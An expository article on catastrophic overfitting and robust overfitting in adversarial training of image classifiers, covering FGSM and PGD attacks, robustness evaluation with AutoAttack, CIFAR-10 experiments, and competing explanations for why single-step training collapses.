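# Catastrophic Overfitting and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training

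## Adversarial training and the two drops in robustness

Adversarial training trains a classifier to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. In image classification, the alteration is usually too small for a person to notice. At each training step, an attack algorithm searches for a harmful change to each training image, and the classifier learns from the altered image with its correct label. Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still gets right under a specific attack, or as robust error, the share it gets wrong.

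A model can lose the robustness it gains from adversarial training before training ends. In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained on a one-step attack, which takes little compute, abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks, even on the images it trained on. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new images, even though the attack stays the same. Researchers can detect the first failure by testing with a stronger attack and the second by testing on new images.

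Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 kept for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. The perturbation radius ε is usually 8/255, so an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task as a min-max problem:

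min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change δ makes to any single value in x. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the average loss low under these perturbations.

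A small inner maximum gives a guarantee against every attack within the radius, including those not yet invented. But the guarantee depends on finding the maximum, which is NP-hard for neural networks, as *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out. Training therefore uses a good perturbation instead of the best one. The training attack computes δ with the weights fixed, and gradient descent then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at x + δ. Training thus lowers the loss under the training attack, which is never above the true inner maximum and may be far below it.

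### The attacks and their cost

The cheapest common attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value rises. FGSM uses only the signs of these rates and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The weight update takes another of each, so each training step requires two gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

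FGSM with a random start first jumps to a random point η in the allowed range and takes its step from there:

η ~ Uniform([−ε, ε]^d), δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

In this formula, d is the number of input values, α is the step size, and "clip" limits every entry of the result to the range from −ε to ε. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, recommended α = 10/255 for a radius of 8/255. Drawing random numbers takes almost no compute, so the method still needs two gradient computations.

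Projected gradient descent with k steps (PGD-k) repeats the same move with a smaller α, and recomputes the gradient each time at the point it has reached:

δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y))), for t = 0, …, k − 1

The starting point δ₀ is zero or random. Each training step needs k + 1 gradient computations, k for the attack and one for the weight update. Training commonly uses ten attack steps of size 2/255.

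Timings by Wong and colleagues fit this count closely. They also timed "free" adversarial training, which takes the perturbation and the weight update from the same backward pass and so needs only one gradient computation per batch. One epoch (one pass through the training set) took 13.08 seconds with the free method, 25.36 with random-start FGSM and 104.94 with PGD-7. Relative to the free method, the last two took 1.9 and 8.0 times as long, close to the predicted 2 and 8. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that a 100-epoch training run on CIFAR-10 took 1,996 seconds with FGSM, 1,902 with random-start FGSM and 6,954 with PGD. One-step training remains attractive because it is faster, despite its tendency to collapse.

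An attack used only to evaluate a finished model can be slower and stronger than one used in training. Wong and colleagues evaluated with 50 PGD steps and ten random restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which gives some reason to trust it. Still, a failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

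PGD can also fail because of numerical rounding. If a network multiplies all its output scores by a large constant, its decisions stay the same, but the predicted probability of the correct class comes so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model and obtained a much more accurate estimate of its robustness by scaling the scores down. This is a case of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients cause an attack to fail and the model looks robust when it is not.

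Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The others are FAB, which uses gradients in a different way, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, only the model's outputs from up to 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, and it is still a standard final check.

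### Why one step is enough when the loss is linear

With so much better attacks available, it may seem odd that FGSM training works at all. The explanation is that FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly when the loss is linear in the input. Write g for the input gradient. A linear loss then satisfies

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The entries of δ do not interact, so the attacker can choose each one separately. Since δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, the term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) reaches that limit. This is the FGSM step, and it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. For example, with a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the loss rises by 0.45.

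Tiny changes can do so much damage because the sum has many terms. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image contributes a little, and at a radius of 8/255 the total rise is about 96 times the average size of a gradient entry.

On a linear loss, PGD's extra steps give it no advantage over FGSM. The gradient is the same everywhere, so every step goes in the same direction and the attack ends at the corner that FGSM reaches in one step. Ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range from any random start. Random-start FGSM does slightly worse. With α = 10/255, some values start too far on the wrong side to reach the limit, so the average rise in loss is 86 percent of the maximum.

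For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, even though the loss is curved. The loss depends only on the score the model gives the correct class, and that score is linear in the input. FGSM lowers the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the largest reduction possible within radius ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent.

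A deep network is nonlinear, but it may be nearly linear within a small radius. Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that FGSM is certain to find the best perturbation if the input gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. If the gradient changes direction between x and x + δ, a single full-length step may not increase the loss, whereas PGD can correct its direction between steps. One-step training is therefore sound as long as the network stays nearly linear around its training images, but the FGSM objective does not enforce this.

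### Defining the two failures

Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" after they saw PGD accuracy on training data fall suddenly to zero during FGSM training. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) gives a more general definition, in which a model is trained on perturbations from attack A and also evaluated with a stronger attack B. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden rise in accuracy under A together with a sudden fall under B, on both the training and test sets. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli add that the model has overfitted to the weaker attack, which is different from overfitting to the training images.

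In a run by Pan (2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*), accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45 to 0.5 percent within one epoch of FGSM training, while the model still classified FGSM-perturbed images correctly. The end state is gradient masking, in which the training attack no longer produces harmful perturbations, so the model in effect trains on clean images. The definition does not mention the number of steps in attack A, and *SORA* (2026) describes the failure as more prevalent in single-step training, not exclusive to it.

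Robust overfitting is a decline in robust test accuracy from its best value while robust training accuracy keeps rising, with both measured under the same attack. This is overfitting in the ordinary sense. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) observed it across four image datasets and named it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the decline is less pronounced at a radius of 2/255 than at larger radii.

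Rice and colleagues describe a test in Appendix A.4 that distinguishes the two failures by running a stronger attack on the training set. If the model has catastrophically overfitted, the attack succeeds there. In robust overfitting, robust error on the training set keeps falling, and only held-out data reveal the failure. A collapse in PGD accuracy on the test set is therefore good evidence that something has gone wrong, but the training-set measurement is needed to tell which failure occurred.

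Checking for the collapse takes little compute. Wong and colleagues found that a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images, at the end of each epoch, was enough to catch it in their runs. However, a check with too weak an attack can miss the collapse. In the run that Pan describes, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack rose to 86 percent during the collapse, while PGD-10 defeated the model.

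The appendix also gives evidence that catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting are distinct. When Rice and colleagues ran FGSM training to convergence with a random start and a step of 10/255, it eventually collapsed. With a step of 7/255 it did not collapse, but its robust test error still rose late in training. A weak training attack can therefore produce robust overfitting without catastrophic overfitting.

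### Splitting the error into two gaps

The same distinction can be written as simple arithmetic. Take three error rates from one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at some point in training:

- A is the training error under the training attack.
- B is the training error under a strong attack.
- C is the test error under the same strong attack.

Adding and subtracting B gives

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

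B − A is the attack gap, the extra training error that the strong attack reveals. C − B is the robust generalization gap, the extra error on new images under the same attack. The left side is the difference between the error shown during training and the error that matters in use. The following invented numbers illustrate the cases where only one gap is present.

| Invented figures, in percent or percentage points | Collapsed run | Robustly overfitted run |
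|---|---|---|
| A: training error, training attack | 10 | 10 |
| B: training error, strong attack | 100 | 10 |
| C: test error, strong attack | 100 | 50 |
| Attack gap, B − A | 90 | 0 |
| Robust generalization gap, C − B | 0 | 40 |
| Total, C − A | 90 | 40 |

Both runs have the same 10 percent error rate during training. In the collapsed run, the attack gap accounts for the whole discrepancy of 90 points. The generalization gap is zero only because the model fails on every training and test image under the strong attack. In the robustly overfitted run, the strong attack causes no errors on the training set beyond those from the training attack, so all 40 points come from the move from training to test images.

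Even a healthy model usually has an attack gap of a few points, because AutoAttack finds some perturbations that PGD misses. In the benchmark of Pan and Yao, a PGD-trained model with weight averaging (a running average of the network's weights) had a test accuracy of 54.2 percent under 50-step PGD and 50.5 percent under AutoAttack. Catastrophic overfitting shows up as a jump in this gap, so a steady difference of that size does not indicate it.

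The generalization gap also needs careful interpretation, because it can widen while test robustness is still improving. Suppose a PGD run has no attack gap, again with invented figures. At epoch 60 the robust error is 50 percent on the training set and 56 percent on the test set. At epoch 100 it is 38 and 49 percent. The gap has grown from 6 to 11 points, but the model has become more robust on new images, so stopping at epoch 60 would have been a mistake. By epoch 200 the errors are 10 and 55 percent. Robust overfitting occurs only in this last stretch, where the gap grew by 34 points while training error fell by 28, so test error rose by 6.

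*Does Order Matter* (2026) likewise treats low robust training error with high robust test error as a separate problem from test performance that worsens with further training. The first problem was reported before robust overfitting was named. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 47 percent robust test accuracy, about 50 points below its robust training accuracy. Those two figures alone don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better. A small gap is not a sign of success either. When Rice and colleagues penalized large weights heavily enough, the training and test curves coincided, but the model was less robust than one they had simply stopped early.

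## How robustness collapses during single-step training

Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective because the models it produced resisted FGSM but not multi-step attacks. "Free" adversarial training also takes a single full-length attack step before each weight update, yet its models withstood PGD. Wong and colleagues thought this was because of where the attack starts. Free training starts from the last perturbation it used, while plain FGSM starts from the unaltered image. They suspected that any nonzero start would make FGSM training work, and short CIFAR-10 runs seemed to confirm it. In the same runs, they found the failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

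### The runs that gave the failure its name

In each run, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255, then attacked the finished model with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. The figures below are averages over three random seeds, which determine the initial weights, the order of the images and the other random choices in a run.

| Start of the FGSM attack | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
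|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

One-step training with a random start and a step of 10/255 took 12 minutes and came within five percentage points of the robust accuracy of PGD-7 training, which reached 50.69 percent in 69 minutes. The two models with no robustness still have good clean accuracy, and one of them has the highest in the table.

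A step of 16/255 is as wide as the whole allowed range, so after clipping, every colour value ends at one of the two limits regardless of where it started, and most of the randomness disappears. In a sweep of step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, robust accuracy improved as the step size increased to 10/255, but fell to zero for steps above 11/255.

The two failing methods had worked for part of the run. When Wong and colleagues stopped training before the drop, the zero-start model scored 38.86 percent and the 16/255 model 40.38 percent. The models had therefore become robust during FGSM training and then lost that robustness. This may explain why earlier attempts seemed hopeless, since anyone who tested only the finished model would have concluded that the method never worked.

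They also checked that their successful models were truly robust. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, they trained networks small enough for an exact solver to compute the true robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this accuracy was 96.8 percent after random-start FGSM training and 96.7 percent after PGD training.

The random start raises the radius at which FGSM training collapses, but does not prevent collapse. Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random-start FGSM still collapses at larger radii, and longer runs have since collapsed at 8/255 too.

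### FGSM accuracy rises as PGD accuracy falls

A model's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under PGD normally move together during training, but they diverge in a collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw this at about epoch 13 of 200 when they trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM at 8/255. FGSM accuracy jumped on both the training and the test images, while PGD-10 accuracy on the test images plunged. Wong and colleagues had already recorded that PGD accuracy plunges on training images too.

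Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed training from epoch 12 and tested the model every few batches, with 196 batches to an epoch. The model stayed robust until about batch 140. Its PGD-10 accuracy then fell, reaching zero by batch 392, roughly 1.3 epochs later. Over the same period, accuracy on FGSM-perturbed images rose to almost the same level whether they applied 20, 60 or 100 percent of the perturbation, which suggests that the FGSM direction was no longer harmful at any length. After batch 392, PGD-10 accuracy remained at zero, and FGSM perturbations at 20 percent of their full length began to cause more errors than those at 60 or 100 percent.

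Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed the same failure when they trained with one step of DeepFool instead of FGSM. DeepFool estimates how far an image lies from the nearest decision boundary and moves it just past that point, so the length of the perturbation varies from image to image. PGD-10 accuracy began to fall at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, while accuracy under one-step DeepFool rose on both data sets. They suggest that this collapse was slower than with FGSM because DeepFool's perturbations shrank during the collapse, whereas FGSM's have a fixed length. Since a collapse can take about 30 epochs instead of one or two, a fall in PGD accuracy alongside a rise in single-step accuracy is a better sign of it than speed.

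### The collapse batch by batch

Most training logs record robust accuracy once per epoch at best, so the collapse appears as a single sudden drop. Pan repeated plain FGSM training at 8/255 and saved the model every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. Across three seeds, the collapse occurred at epochs 19 to 21 of 100.

Between the last healthy copy and the first collapsed one, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44 to 11 percent, while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. Pan also found that the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD-10 perturbations fell from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same 100 batches. The two perturbations had become perpendicular, so FGSM was no longer a fair substitute for PGD.

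Someone watching only the training loss and clean accuracy would see nothing alarming in these 100 batches. The higher clean accuracy is to be expected, since the model is by then in effect training on clean images. Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss. In a separate run that saved a copy of the model every 25 batches, the drop in robustness took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

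A drop in the cosine may provide a short warning before robustness collapses. With measurements every 50 batches, the cosine declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches (half to four fifths of an epoch) before PGD-10 accuracy fell. However, in the run that saved copies of the model every 100 batches, the cosine was still 0.82 in the last robust copy. The gradual decline comes from smoothed curves, and smoothing spreads a sudden drop over neighbouring measurements, so the true warning period may be shorter.

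The cosine also became more erratic. In two closely monitored runs, its variance grew by a factor of 150 to 280 during the last 3,000 batches before the drop, or about eight epochs. Researchers who study sudden transitions in other systems call this pattern critical slowing down. Pan looked for similar signs in the once-per-epoch accuracy curves from Pan and Yao's benchmark and found them in only 3 of 11 collapsing runs.

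The misleading robust accuracy of 86 percent under PGD-3 appeared after the cosine had declined. That attack takes three steps of 2/255, so it moves a colour value by at most 6/255 from its starting point. According to Pan, attacks with few steps stall in a region where the loss is nearly flat, while longer attacks get through it and still find the decision boundary. The 86 percent figure should raise suspicion by itself, because the best method in Pan and Yao's benchmark reached 57 percent on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10, and seven fewer steps would not normally explain the difference.

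A running average of the weights responds much more slowly. In Pan's run, the averaged model kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44 to 46 percent while the current weights collapsed. In the 11 collapsing CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, the averaged model collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four cases and did not collapse in the other seven. This matters when interpreting published scores. Pan and Yao report 37.28 percent under AutoAttack for plain FGSM, which ends near zero in other papers. They use weight averaging and test the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so their score is weak evidence about whether the training run collapsed.

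### Which images fail first

Even when robustness drops within 75 batches, individual images fail at different times. Pan attacked the same 1,000 held-out images at each saved copy of the model, using the same random starting points, and noted when each image became permanently vulnerable. Of the images that were robust at first, 16 percent failed at least 100 batches before the median image.

Before the collapse, the images that failed early already had smaller margins than the others, with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62. The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained model, so the order depends partly on the images themselves. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order.

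Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, sorted the images by a different measure, the length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. They first trained a ResNet-18 using random-start FGSM with a step of 10/255, which did not cause a collapse, and averaged each training image's gradient length over the 30 epochs. They then trained a new model with a step of 14/255 to provoke a collapse. The collapse appeared first in the tenth of the images with the largest gradients. For these images, the loss began to peak in the middle of the allowed range instead of at its edge, where FGSM places its adversarial examples. The loss was less distorted around the tenth with the smallest gradients.

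The two orderings are compatible. With cross-entropy loss, the input gradient tends to shrink as the model becomes more confident in the correct class, so an image with a small margin often has a large gradient.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether images with large gradients help cause the collapse, in addition to failing first. They trained separate models on the 20, 30 or 40 percent of images with the largest gradients and on equally sized groups with the smallest gradients, keeping the number of weight updates the same. With a step of 10/255 at a radius of 8/255, none of the models collapsed. As they lengthened the step, the models trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. This is better evidence of a causal role than the order of failure within a run, because the experiment changes which images the model learns from.

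### Larger radii

The clearest risk factor is the perturbation radius. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (*Make Some Noise*, 2022) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at radii from 2/255 to 16/255. They then attacked each model at its training radius with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. The entries are mean robust accuracies in percent over three seeds.

| Training attack | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
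|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 56.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 54.9 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD-2 | 57.4 | 49.6 | 43.3 | 38.1 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| PGD-10 | 58.9 | 51.3 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 36.0 | 32.2 |

A larger radius makes the task harder for every method, and PGD-10 training loses a few points of robust accuracy with each increase. FGSM training stays close to PGD-10 up to a threshold, then loses all robustness. Plain FGSM is less than three points behind PGD-10 at 6/255 but has no robustness left at 8/255. AutoAttack confirmed this drop, with 54.0 percent robust accuracy at 6/255 and zero at 8/255. A random start raises the threshold by one column, and a second attack step raises it further. At 14/255, however, the PGD-2 runs had a standard deviation of 15 points, a sign that some seeds had failed and others had not.

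The threshold depends on the network and the data. With VGG-16, an older network design, plain FGSM gave 44.0 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 but failed at 10/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it gave 25.9 percent at 4/255 and 0.08 percent at 6/255. De Jorge and colleagues also saw collapses when they limited the perturbation's total or Euclidean size instead of its largest entry, though mostly at sizes well above those researchers usually test.

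Training at a larger radius than necessary is a poor way to gain a safety margin. When de Jorge and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM at 12/255 and attacked at only 8/255, robust accuracy was zero, compared with 46.1 percent after training at 8/255. Clean accuracy also does not rise consistently at large radii. At 14/255, the collapsed random-start models averaged 43.6 percent on clean images, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

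### Longer steps

A larger step also makes collapse more likely. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with zero-start FGSM at various step sizes and tested every final model at a radius of 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 20.1 percent with a step of 1/255 to 36.4 percent with 5/255, then dropped to 0.1 percent with 6/255. The largest step that avoided collapse gave the highest robust accuracy, so tuning the step size for robustness moves training closer to collapse.

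With a zero start, the step is the entire perturbation, so training with a step of 5/255 is the same as training at a radius of 5/255, and step size and radius are a single risk factor. A random start separates them. In 200-epoch runs with a random start, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that training collapsed when the step exceeded 8/255, whether the radius was 8/255 or 16/255. At least in this setting, the absolute length of the step mattered more than its ratio to the radius.

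### Longer training

Wong and colleagues had used a step of 10/255 at a radius of 8/255 without catastrophic overfitting, even though that step is larger than the limit Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found. The two experiments differ in batch size, learning-rate schedule and length (30 and 200 epochs, respectively).

*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports long CIFAR-10 runs of plain and random-start FGSM, averaged over three repetitions. Plain FGSM collapsed at around epoch 30 and random-start FGSM at around epoch 180. In both cases, accuracy under 50-step PGD dropped as FGSM accuracy rose, while training with PGD-7 remained stable. Stopping the random-start run at epoch 150 would have missed its collapse. However, these epoch counts do not transfer directly to other training schedules. Plain FGSM failed at epoch 13 in one of the experiments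 above, at epochs 19 to 21 in another, and before the end of the 30-epoch runs.

A remedy that works in a short run can also fail when training lasts longer. GradAlign is a penalty that keeps the input gradient pointing the same way throughout the allowed range. De Jorge and colleagues found that its default strength of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 prevented collapse on the 30-epoch schedule but not on a longer one, for which they used 0.632.

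### The choice of seed

Near the threshold, two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different robust accuracy. An early example is a variant of FGSM from Tramèr and colleagues, which takes a random step of half the radius and then a gradient step of the same length. When Wong and colleagues trained models with it on MNIST using ten seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.6 percent with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. Their own variant, which uses a random start and a full-length gradient step, averaged 86.2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

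More recent methods vary as much between seeds. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, which uses three seeds per method, random-start FGSM averaged 43.1 percent AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. ELLE, a method that penalizes nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 32.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at 47 percent and one at 3 percent would give nearly the same mean and standard deviation, so the mean may not be close to the accuracy of any model the method produces.

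Pan reports results for each seed of a one-step method that penalizes differences between the model's outputs for clean and perturbed images. Two of the four seeds did not collapse and averaged 50.7 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. The other two ended at 7.6 and 7.5 percent. Testing the model during training can also change which seeds collapse. Tests added between batches use up random numbers, which alters later random choices in the run, and Pan found that different seeds collapsed when these tests were added.

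A few successful runs are therefore weak evidence that a method is safe. If a method collapses with probability p, then n independent runs all avoid collapse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of four runs collapses, the collapse rate could still be as high as 53 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, as Pan notes about the paper's own remedy. For three seeds, the number used for most of the averages above, the upper limit is 63 percent.

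## Why the single-step attack stops finding adversarial examples

One-step training depends on a nearly linear loss, but in a collapsed model the loss curves so sharply around each image that one full-length step misses the harmful perturbations. Researchers broadly agree on this description but not on why training makes the loss so curved.

### A loss that rises and falls within the radius

A loss with a single input value is enough to show the problem. Let the perturbation δ range from 0 to 8, in units of 1/255, and let the loss be

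ℓ(δ) = 0.2 + δ(8 − δ)/8

| Perturbation δ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The slope at the clean input is 1, so FGSM moves the full 8 in the positive direction. A linear loss would reach 8.2 there, but this one has returned to 0.2, its value at the clean input. PGD with steps of 2 moves to 2 and then to 4, where it stops because the slope is zero and the loss is at its maximum of 2.2.

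If the loss starts with slope g and bends downward with curvature c, an FGSM step of length ε changes it by gε − cε²/2. With g = 1, c = 1/4 and a radius of ε = 8, the change is 8 − 8 = 0. With a radius of 4, FGSM would reach the peak of the same loss. The curvature term grows with the square of the radius, while the slope term grows only in proportion to it, which helps explain why one-step training works up to a threshold radius and fails beyond it.

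Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. They attacked a robust and a collapsed CIFAR-10 model with PGD and plotted a histogram of the changes to the colour values. The changes tended to lie near the limits of the allowed range for the robust model, while more of them lay between zero and the limits for the collapsed one. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) also found that PGD-7 perturbations shrink on average when a model collapses.

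An image can be perturbed in thousands of directions, unlike the one-dimensional example. In the run that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed batch by batch, the harmful perturbations lay outside the FGSM direction while PGD-10 accuracy was falling. The rise and fall in loss along the FGSM direction appeared only later.

### Measuring the loss of linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a measure of local linearity called gradient alignment. It compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the radius:

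alignment = E[cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))], with η ~ Uniform([−ε, ε]^d)

An alignment of 1 means the gradient points the same way everywhere, as it does for a linear loss. At 0, the gradient's direction at the image does not, on average, predict its direction nearby. In the one-input example, the cosine is 1 for points below 4 and −1 for points above it, so the average over the range is 0. The GradAlign penalty is one minus the alignment.

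When training starts, the gradients at nearby inputs are normally well aligned. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) describe a theoretical result by Andriushchenko and Flammarion that limits the angle between these gradients in a suitably initialized network. They think this partly explains why the collapse takes several epochs to occur.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli computed the training perturbation twice for the same image and model, from different random starts. When the model collapsed, the cosine between the two perturbations fell to almost 0, meaning they were nearly perpendicular. The gradient signs at one random point no longer predicted those at another. Pan tracked a different cosine, the one between the FGSM and PGD directions.

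In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over 100 training images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature rose at a similar rate under FGSM and PGD training during the first epochs. It then levelled off under PGD but rose sharply under FGSM as the model collapsed. Rising curvature early in training is therefore not a sign of failure by itself.

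### Why the collapse sustains itself

Once FGSM stops finding harmful perturbations, training no longer corrects the curvature. In the one-input example, FGSM trains the network at δ = 8, where the loss is already 0.2. The loss of 2.2 at δ = 4 never enters the training objective, so the weight updates are not computed to reduce it. PGD trains at the peak, so the next update lowers the loss there.

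Training on nearly clean images also explains why the network fails to recover, since only an effective attack would make it robust again.

With a random start, the network sometimes recovers from catastrophic overfitting. Golgooni and colleagues report that Li and colleagues (2020) found brief collapses even in random-start runs that ended well. Li and colleagues suggested that the noise helps the network recover, though not reliably. The step sizes fit this idea, because a step of 10/255, unlike one of 16/255, leaves some colour values inside the allowed range, where training can still encounter the hidden errors.

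This feedback keeps a collapsed model collapsed, but it cannot explain why the attack first fails. A cause of that failure should be present before robustness falls, and changing it alone should change whether the model collapses. Few proposed causes have passed both tests.

### Restricted, long or uniform perturbations

Wong and colleagues blamed catastrophic overfitting on the limited variety of FGSM perturbations. From a zero start, FGSM changes each colour value by −ε, 0 or ε, so the network may learn to resist only those changes. Their histogram is consistent with this explanation, but the results of experiments that restricted perturbations in this way are not. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD perturbations moved to the corners of the allowed region and saw no collapse.

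Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested the same idea with a one-step attack. They started every value at either −ε or ε and took a step of ε, which again leaves only −ε, 0 and ε. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 80.6 percent, compared with 86.1 percent with the ordinary random start. Training only on these values reduces robustness but doesn't necessarily destroy it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead suggested that a random start helps by shortening the average perturbation. To test this, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli lengthened each random-start perturbation to the Euclidean length of a plain FGSM perturbation. At a radius of 8/255, models trained with steps of up to 0.75ε avoided collapse, with final robust accuracies of 34 to 36 percent. Robust accuracy fell to 10 percent with a step of ε and to zero with plain FGSM. All these perturbations had the same length, so their direction must matter too.

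In a further experiment, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli applied the attack's step from one random point but took the gradient at a mixture of that point and a second one. The more weight they gave the second point, the earlier training collapsed, although the perturbations before the collapse were almost equally varied. They concluded that variety alone does not prevent collapse. The result also fits the linearity explanation, since a gradient measured farther from the starting point is a worse guide to the loss there.

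### Distorted boundaries and large gradients

Kim, Lee and Lee attribute the collapse to distorted decision boundaries. FGSM trains the network at the far end of each step, so the network can classify that point correctly while a region of wrong answers forms closer to the clean image. In their collapsed models, short perturbations caused errors that longer ones did not. They propose testing several fractions of each FGSM step and training on the shortest one that causes an error.

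The timing suggests that this distortion is not the trigger. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, PGD-10 accuracy had already reached zero when the new boundary appeared along the FGSM direction. When they trained a model with one-step DeepFool, the perturbations shrank during the collapse and no such boundary developed.

The decision boundary also changed more broadly while FGSM robustness was falling. A multi-step version of DeepFool needed more iterations to reach the nearest boundary, and that boundary was closer to the clean images. However, a closer boundary is almost the same thing as lower robustness, so the distance measurement cannot show which change caused the other.

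The average length of the input gradient also rose quickly only after PGD-10 accuracy had reached zero, too late to have started the collapse. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on large-gradient images collapsed first, but their experiments are not about this late rise, because those images already have large gradients in a run that does not collapse.

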